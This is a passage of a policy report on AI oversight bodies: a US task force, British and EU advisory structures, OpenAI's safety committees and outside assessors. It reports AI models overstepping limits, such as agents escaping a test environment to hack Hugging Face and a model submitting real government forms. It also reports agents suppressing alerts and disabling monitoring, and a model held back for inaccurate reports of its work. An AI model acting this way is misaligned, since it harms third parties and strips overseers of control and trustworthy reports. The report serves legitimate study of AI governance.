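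The charter requires the Force to plan responses to AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation", a phrase quoted by Arab News. The Force must also recommend better ways to respond under the government's existing legal powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of the risks. The government can extend the Force's work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency.

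Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Clayton explaining why he wants one body to coordinate all this. He promised a "whole-of-government approach" and compared AI to aviation, where he said the country had promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The two goals can support each other, since an industry whose products kill customers will struggle to grow. But the Atomic Energy Commission was also responsible for both when it approved the Fermi reactor despite its safety committee's doubts.

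### The first five weeks

The Force's first case involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic disclosed in October that it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications filed in May and August, none of which the department processed.

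The Force's leaders told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. They warned that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not say what the penalty would be.

On 15 October the Force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from this meeting, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027. The Force commissioned the PCAST report, which will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". It also planned a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that would include the Justice Department and the FTC. Clayton and the national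 cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge by AI companies. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Michael got the job of designing the system through which companies will report breaches and other incidents. He already oversees AI at the Pentagon, where the deputy secretary had moved AI strategy, development and implementation under the chief technology officer. According to DefenseScoop, the deputy secretary wanted to deliver new systems faster, connect research more closely with operations, settle who would maintain and pay for shared platforms, and simplify oversight. The Pentagon is also a customer of AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to use eight companies' systems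 on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Michael therefore has the expertise to understand an incident report and some leverage over the companies that send them, but his department has a reason to want their models in service.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, and work with Clayton. *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, reads the memo behind the announcement as saying that the new unit will be the department's main contact with the Force and will absorb a task force created in January to challenge state AI laws. If that is right, the department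 has the same number of task forces as before, but their work has grown from one kind of lawsuit to nearly everything it does on AI.

Congress has also added a coordinating body. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* sets up a Pentagon committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The members it names are mainly senior defence officials, and the secretary decides which innovation centres and other parts of the department may join them, so the committee may not bring in any independent advice.

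### Who can reach the Force?

PCAST gives outside scientists their clearest route to decision-makers. The Force requested PCAST's report, and Sacks can speak for it in both bodies, though he could also soften it before it reaches the Force. The report may show how the Force treats unwelcome advice, because Sacks and Clayton have taken different public positions. According to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, Sacks has backed the idea of slowing AI development, though he told the companies to stop pretending they needed permission, while Clayton has rejected a pause. If PCAST recommended both clearer incident forms and slower development, comparing the Force's responses would be informative. The White House account of the meeting includes no promise to publish the report or answer it.

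Scientists outside PCAST have a less direct route. The Force says it will consult AI developers, other industry representatives, consumer and civil liberties groups, and law enforcement, among others. Trump's list added religious organisations. Neither list includes independent researchers, though some work for the listed groups.

NIST is easier for researchers to reach. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere joined a workshop on handling AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans a standing group for people who work on AI incidents. NIST is using a smaller group, Task Group 8, to discuss how to monitor and contain AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

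Some of this advice already appears in published guidance. On 16 October, the day after the Force met, CAISSI, CISA and NSA (2026) released ten voluntary practices for AI companies whose agents act without authorisation during training or testing. Task Group 8 had commented on the document. The practices include stopping the behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. ExecutiveGov traces the guidance to the May workshop and a White House plan of July 2025, which suggests that the Force did not prompt it.

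The guidance could let CAISSI influence the Force's work indirectly. Michael has to decide what companies must report and when, and CAISSI has just helped describe a good response. If he builds on its practices, advice from 400 workshop participants may affect what the Force is told, although none of them will meet its members. He does not have to use those practices, however, and neither Stan nor the White House account mentions a seat for CAISSI. The centre could gain a lot if the government gave it the Force's functions permanently. An intelligence agency in that role would have better secret information but would find it harder to consult outsiders.

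### Britain kept the staff

In 2023, without a change of governing party, the British government closed two groups of outside advisers, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The AI Council brought together people from industry, universities and public bodies. Its 2021 roadmap called for a national AI strategy, which the government published later that year. The Centre's board advised it on questions such as bias in automated decisions. Ministers had originally intended to give the Centre a basis in statute, but never did.

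By then Rishi Sunak's government was more concerned with the most advanced models. It announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 and put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge, with direct access to the prime minister. In September, the month the ethics centre's board closed, the taskforce named its own external board, which included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Christiano and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute two months later, the government said this board would advise the institute.

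The best explanation for these dates is that the new bodies replaced the old ones, but they did not take over all the old work. The government described the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its researchers could test whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, which the AI Council had never been equipped to do. The council's work on skills, data and the use of AI by ordinary businesses did not suit a group of model testers. The ethics centre lost its outside board, but its civil servants continued under a new name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

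Labour kept the institute after winning the general election in July 2024. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he planned to make it an independent body by law, but it was still part of his department when he renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower focus probably made its advice easier for ministers to use, but it also removed a topic on which they might have found the advice awkward.

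### The EU's qualified alert

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already tried temporary outside advice. Its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote ethics guidelines in 2019 and ended when its mandate ran out in 2020. The AI Act of 2024 provides for more durable bodies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. An advisory forum of companies, civil society groups and academics must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The Act also requires a scientific panel of experts independent of AI companies, and in June 2025 the Commission invited applications for 60 places on it.

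According to the Act's preamble, the EU put the Commission in charge of general-purpose models because expertise is scarce and one central office can make better use of it than 27 national ones. This centralisation makes the scientific panel's relationship with the AI Office unusually important, since a national regulator cannot easily act on a warning that the office ignores.

Article 90 lets the panel contact the AI Office without being asked, by sending a "qualified alert". The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category that carries extra safety duties for the company. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. It can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

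Under Article 90, once the Commission has received an alert and informed the AI Board, it may use its powers to investigate. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and, if it finds a serious risk, ask the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The article does not require the Commission to investigate, reply to the panel by a deadline or publish the alert. The Commission must tell the Board about any measures it takes, but the article does not clearly oblige it to tell anyone why it did nothing.

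There are good reasons to let the Commission decide whether to investigate an alert. An alert is a reasoned suspicion, not proof, and an investigation takes up staff who could be looking at another model. Automatic investigations would also give a group of appointed scientists considerable power over companies without holding them accountable for mistakes. None of these reasons rules out requiring the Commission to reply. The US nuclear regulator had to answer its reactor committee within 90 days, but it could still say no.

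The panel also depends on the Commission for evidence. To get a company's internal documents, it must make a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then ask the company for them. The Commission selects the panel's members as well. The scientists can put a subject on the agenda more easily than most of the councils described so far, but the Commission controls much of what they can find out beforehand and decides what happens afterwards.

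### Elections, replacements and statutes

A change of administration best explains what happened to the two homeland security boards, and replacement best explains the British closures of 2023. Neither explanation is complete, because the American and British institutes both survived a change of governing party without statutory protection. Their employees could test models, and new governments could use that ability for their own purposes. Part-time advisers mostly offer judgement, which an incoming government usually thinks it can get from people it trusts more. There are few cases to compare, and both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 as what their governments wanted from them changed.

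A body set up by statute is harder to abolish. The Commission could not get rid of its scientific panel without a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states. The panel is still too new to show whether a guaranteed place will lead to influence. The American experience is discouraging, because the National AI Advisory Committee also has a basis in law but has not become the White House's main source of advice.

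Congress also has less power than it once did to protect American officials from removal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president needed a good reason to remove an FTC commissioner, overturning a 1935 precedent. Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) explains that commissioners now serve at the president's will, although the law still gives the agency several members with staggered terms. The ruling concerned officials who enforce the law, not advisers, but Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, can now lose his FTC job if he displeases the president, to whom the Force reports.

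## What happened at OpenAI as its safety bodies multiplied?

OpenAI built most of its safety bodies in about three years. In late 2023 it created a staff group to advise its executives on dangerous models. By November 2026 it also had a board committee that could delay a release, a council of mental health experts, a Mission Advisory Council and agreements with four outside assessors. Over the same period it disbanded or reorganised several safety teams. The board committee's formal powers grew, but outsiders know very little about how it has used them.

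### Who sends what to whom

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows most clearly how a test result leads to a decision. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would make an existing danger much worse, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create an unprecedented one.

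Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of staff leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how they would prevent harm and how well those measures work. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

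OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees that decision and can delay a release. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. For example, if tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a known toxin, the advisory group might recommend releasing it only to vetted laboratories. The executives could overrule the group and release the model to everyone unless the SSC stopped them.

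| Body | Members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI staff | Recommends safeguards and whether to release a model |
| Leadership | OpenAI executives | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Oversees the decision and can delay a release |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Outside researchers and clinicians | Advises on users' mental health |
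| Mission Advisory Council | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside assessors | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Study agreed subjects and publish some of their findings |

The advisory group probably has more influence than its title suggests. It has considerable real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, because busy executives will often accept a proposal from people who have read the reports. It also decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases and approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the thresholds depend. But it is meant to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it is under some pressure to ask for less.

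### From advice to the power to delay

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had earlier run a joint safety board with the power to approve models. Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. If the report is right, the board's power did not help because nobody had asked it to review the model.

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, weeks after its board dismissed and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. A new preparedness team would test models and write reports, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI would release only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. It created the advisory group to prepare leadership and the board for safety decisions, and gave the group a fast-track process for emergencies.

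Under this first version, the group would send its reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors", as quoted in Asian Lite's *OpenAI gives board veto power on risky AI*. Leadership would make decisions, and the board could reverse them. Sending the reports to both at once would have made it hard for executives to soften bad news before it reached the directors.

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its original members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior staff (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine therefore worked for the company, and Altman was helping to oversee decisions for which he was responsible. But the staff members knew the models well, since they included the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first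 task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices.

In September 2024 Altman and the staff members left the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. According to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), the committee's powers grew from making recommendations to delaying launches.

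The new committee was more independent, but it had less technical knowledge and relied on the company for it. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and that the committee would also receive regular reports and talk to safety staff. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI was launching at the time. Talking to staff lets the committee check what executives tell it, if the staff feel free to speak.

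In its February 2025 report on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the group evaluated risks and made recommendations to leadership, while the SSC oversaw major releases. The main text of the April framework keeps this division of labour. It sends the group's recommendations to leadership for a final decision, but omits the earlier promise to send reports to the board at the same time. The SSC may still see the reports early, but the 2023 wording made this much clearer.

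### The teams that supply the evidence

While the board committee was gaining power, the safety teams below it kept changing. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, lists the departures. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and in October it disbanded the team that advised on its readiness for human-level AI. Aleksander Mądry, the head of the preparedness team, moved to another job in July 2024, and his successor left the post within a year. Of the five staff members on the original SSC, only two were still in the same or similar jobs by April 2025.

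A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under the SAG, whose chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at the company for five years. The group's leadership would rotate, with one-year terms. Testing for catastrophic risks was by then spread across several teams. The updated framework does not name the SAG's members. One former employee complained that safety information was so compartmentalised that staff could not tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

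OpenAI also dissolved a seven-person mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its goal of AI that benefits everyone. The team's leader became "chief futurist" and the rest joined other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson denied this, telling Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin's article was published before anyone asked OpenAI for comment, and the denial was added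 in an update.

The two sides agree that specialists in different teams handle different risks, but disagree about whether these people still amount to a preparedness team. It is also hard to tell how much changed that July, because OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams in April 2025. Under this arrangement, a cybersecurity specialist who works with the people building the model will probably notice a problem sooner, but somebody has to combine the specialists' results. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at improving AI systems might be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude. The need to combine results makes the advisory group more important and gives Jain considerable control over what reaches it.

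### Promises to two attorneys general

Until October 2025 the SSC depended on OpenAI's board for its existence. The company then reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained promises in return for allowing it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms agreed with that state, under which the non-profit kept control of the new corporation.

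Not For Private Gain (2026), which has followed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. The most important, in its view, allows directors of the corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide a question of safety or security. The rule is hard to enforce because a director who wants an early release can usually argue that it serves the mission. But it gives a cautious director legal grounds to reject a colleague's argument about the share price.

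Delaware also required that, within a year of the reorganisation, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the corporation's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes in its governance, which would make it harder for the company to weaken the committee quietly.

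The agreements improved the chair's access to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the corporation's board as an observer and see what it receives about AI safety decisions, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). He can learn about a launch while the directors are still discussing it. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors would have to rely on employees of the company it oversees for most of its analysis.

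### The other two councils

The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI also dates from October 2025. Its members are outside specialists in subjects such as child development, psychiatry and how people use technology. They meet regularly with OpenAI's teams to advise on questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", so the council's role is purely advisory.

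Some evidence suggests that the council's members have influenced OpenAI. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted several of its future members about parental controls. OpenAI says they helped decide which controls to build first and shaped the wording of alerts to parents whose teenager might be in distress. This is the company's own account, and it concerns advice the company had little reason to resist. A recommendation to remove a popular feature would be a better test of the council's influence.

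The well-being council's work overlaps with the SSC's. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee also considers AI's effects on people's mental health. The advisory group's formal process covers only much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of thousands of people. If the council's advice reaches the committee, it could therefore supply expertise that the group's reports are not designed to provide.

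The Mission Advisory Council is more obscure. In October 2026, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter to the council, the SSC and the SAG about their dismissal from OpenAI. They wrote that all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety, but did not explain who sat on the council or what it could do.

### New rules after the Hugging Face attack

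In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The framework's sequence of reports and recommendations was built mainly around releases, but the model behind these agents was still in testing. A committee that waits for a report would also have been too slow to stop the attack, much as NASA's safety panel could not have helped during *Columbia*'s last flight.

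OpenAI responded by giving staff and automated systems more responsibility for stopping a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules announced in August. OpenAI wanted its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an alert suggested a serious breach, the responsible teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

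The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and, for two weeks, paused some training of models intended for release. In September it published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The guidelines recommend an alert system that can call a staff member and automatically pause training before a model does harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

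On 20 September a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The new system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

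OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September breach is stronger evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it designed the replay. Neither result shows that the system would catch a model that tried to disable it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

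These changes suit the speed of the problem, but when someone must decide within half an hour, the SAG and SSC can influence the decision mainly by setting the rules beforehand. They can also check afterwards whether staff followed those rules or quietly dismissed too many alerts.

OpenAI's main safety rules were out of date when it needed them. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards for that level. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It was still rewriting the framework later that month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra until it could meet stricter standards,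 but allowed some training and testing to continue.

### Who cleared Astra?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. The SSC had the final say on whether to release such models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch reporting. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of them.

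A "final say" suggests that no major model is released until the committee agrees. OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the committee the authority to delay a launch, which it shared with the full board. Kolter described its power more modestly, saying that it could "request delays" until the company had taken certain precautions. Under these last two descriptions, the company could release a model unless the committee objected. Astra's release is compatible with all three. The committee may have examined the model closely and approved it, attached conditions, or raised no objection.

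The decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is no easier to attribute. In late September Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. The company had been trying to balance these aims against reducing "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task became difficult, and the new model did better on that. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the source of these quotations, does not mention the SSC.

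This cautious decision had a commercial cost, so it is reasonable evidence that safety concerns influenced OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of the committee's influence, because Jain's staff or the executives could have made the decision on their own, particularly after a summer of embarrassing incidents. They might also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to object, and outsiders could not see that kind of influence.

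### A sceptic joins, and three researchers leave

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC. He had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a widely used method of training models with human feedback, so the committee gained another member who could question technical claims. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also became a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. He appears to be the second director, after Kolter, who sits only on the non-profit's board. Delaware had required OpenAI to have a second such director by late October.

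In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was about 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He said that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

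Crawford and Sobel's model suggests that executives would discount the warnings of someone so much more worried than they are. On the committee, however, Christiano only has to persuade enough of his fellow members to use a power they already have. His appointment is a sign that the board wanted to hear serious criticism, though it also lets OpenAI benefit from a respected critic's reputation.

A month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI apparently dismissed the three for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders.

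In their letter, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the mandates of their jobs. They said OpenAI was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni said he had coordinated his outside work with board members and senior executives. Wang, who had been given access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email there and reported it within minutes. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have evidence that they did not mention.

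The dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could affect what the safety bodies learn. The researchers warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The SSC gets much of its information from the company's leadership, so candid staff are one of the few ways it can learn what is missing from a briefing. A frightened employee might leave an awkward result out of a report, and neither the advisory group nor the committee would know to ask about it. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, to keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and to share their letter widely inside the company.

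The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Altman had made that promise on 12 September, after OpenAI's rival Anthropic made a similar pledge. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give outsiders much less access. OpenAI's agreements the following month partly answered this concern.

### Four assessors, with limits

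On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Thezvi gives the terms in more detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material from reports |
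| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

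The assessors will see unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and other material that outsiders rarely see. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If a redaction weakens the evidence, Apollo may explain how.

Access to staff is much more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would give an engineer good reason not to report that her manager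 had misled the assessors.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a real protection, but readers may learn only that something is missing.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. A company also has legitimate reasons to be careful. Internal messages may contain personal information or trade secrets, and letting more people handle dangerous models creates security risks.

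Even so, the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Employees don't normally have to leave after six weeks or get permission to speak to a colleague. Balesni later recalled seeing outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's public commitment. Thezvi also objects that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had wanted to examine internal incidents, but the first phase covers only one training run.

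Calvin thought METR's scope was very narrow but the agreements were a reasonable first step. A second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, could be more relevant to the safety bodies. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information about how test results affect decisions to release models, which might show whether the evidence reaches the people who decide.

### "May be reviewed"

Under the updated process OpenAI described on 18 November, models move from research to internal use and then to public release, and need a safety review before they advance. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC.

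The 2025 framework was firmer about the role of the SAG, which received a Capabilities Report on every covered model and judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. If "may" means that OpenAI now chooses which determinations to send to the SAG, a form of referral that was mandatory has become optional.

A more innocent reading is also possible. With reviews at three stages and constant monitoring, OpenAI probably makes many more safety determinations than it did in 2025, and sending every minor one to a committee of senior staff would be wasteful. The group could see a smaller share of determinations and still see every important one, as could happen with the FDA's advisory committees. The wording also comes from a blog post, which may be less exact than a formal rule. But outsiders cannot tell which reading is right unless OpenAI explains what must go to the group and who decides.

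OpenAI has a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. It partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. Legal duties can make a company's promises more durable, but the overlap makes it harder to establish which body must see a decision and under which rules.

The public record is thinnest on how much influence the SAG and the SSC have. It contains no minutes from either body and no figures for how often they meet. It also doesn't show how many of the SAG's recommendations leadership has rejected, or whether the SSC has ever used its power to delay a release. When O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted or modified a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning,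 and employees can request summaries of its recommendations, so many of these records should exist even though outsiders cannot see them.

Confidentiality helps candour here, as it does at PCAST, but OpenAI could publish some facts without losing that benefit. It could release yearly counts of meetings, recommendations and rejections without revealing trade secrets. These would help outsiders tell whether a committee seldom objects because it rarely needs to or because it rarely hears about problems.

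A court may get some of this information first. On the day OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He alleged that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and blamed a culture that puts rapid development before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose board appoints the SSC, so the state may ask for the committee's minutes and the advice it received, though a judge could keep those documents sealed.

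## How do safety bodies at other AI companies reach the people who decide?

At OpenAI, a committee of directors can delay a release. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, safety recommendations mostly go to executives or senior staff, who often also decide what to do about them. Anthropic has added the most oversight of that decision. A safety officer must approve the decision, a trust chooses most of the company's directors, and six outside evaluators have worked inside the company since October 2026.

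### Two outside boards that failed

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member declined to serve. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company had chosen members whom many of its staff would not accept, and it could easily drop the council. The council had not lost influence to other advisers, and it had not yet given any advice that Google could dislike.

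Axon's ethics board got much further in reaching the company's decision-makers. In 2022, most of the board advised against even a small police trial of taser-equipped drones. Axon therefore knew the board's view when, some weeks later, it announced a more ambitious plan to put such drones in schools. Public criticism then led the company to pause the project, which the board's vote had not done. Board members can also resign in protest, but they cannot use that form of pressure again.

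### Insiders advising insiders

The larger companies now rely mostly on their own staff for this kind of advice. The table shows Anthropic's arrangements under its July 2026 policy and those of the other four companies under the frameworks they had in 2025.

| Company | Who receives the recommendation | Who can overrule it | Who learns of the decision | Who can dissolve the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
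| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, by changing the policy after consulting the Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Unclear | Unclear | Google's management |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same executives | Unclear | Microsoft's management |
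| Meta | A leadership team | The same team | Unclear | Meta's management |
| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Unclear | Unclear | xAI's management |

Google's councils had the strongest formal role of the last four, because they approved the plan for handling a model that might have reached a dangerous level of ability. Microsoft's executives could accept or reject a recommendation arguing that a model's safeguards were good enough. Meta's leadership team could ask for more tests or safeguards before approving a release. xAI planned to make individual employees responsible for risks such as weapons and loss of control, so people would know whom to ask about a danger, but this would not establish who could stop a launch.

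Meta's Oversight Board is better protected from management than these groups are, but a dangerous model would not normally come before it.

### What the frameworks promised

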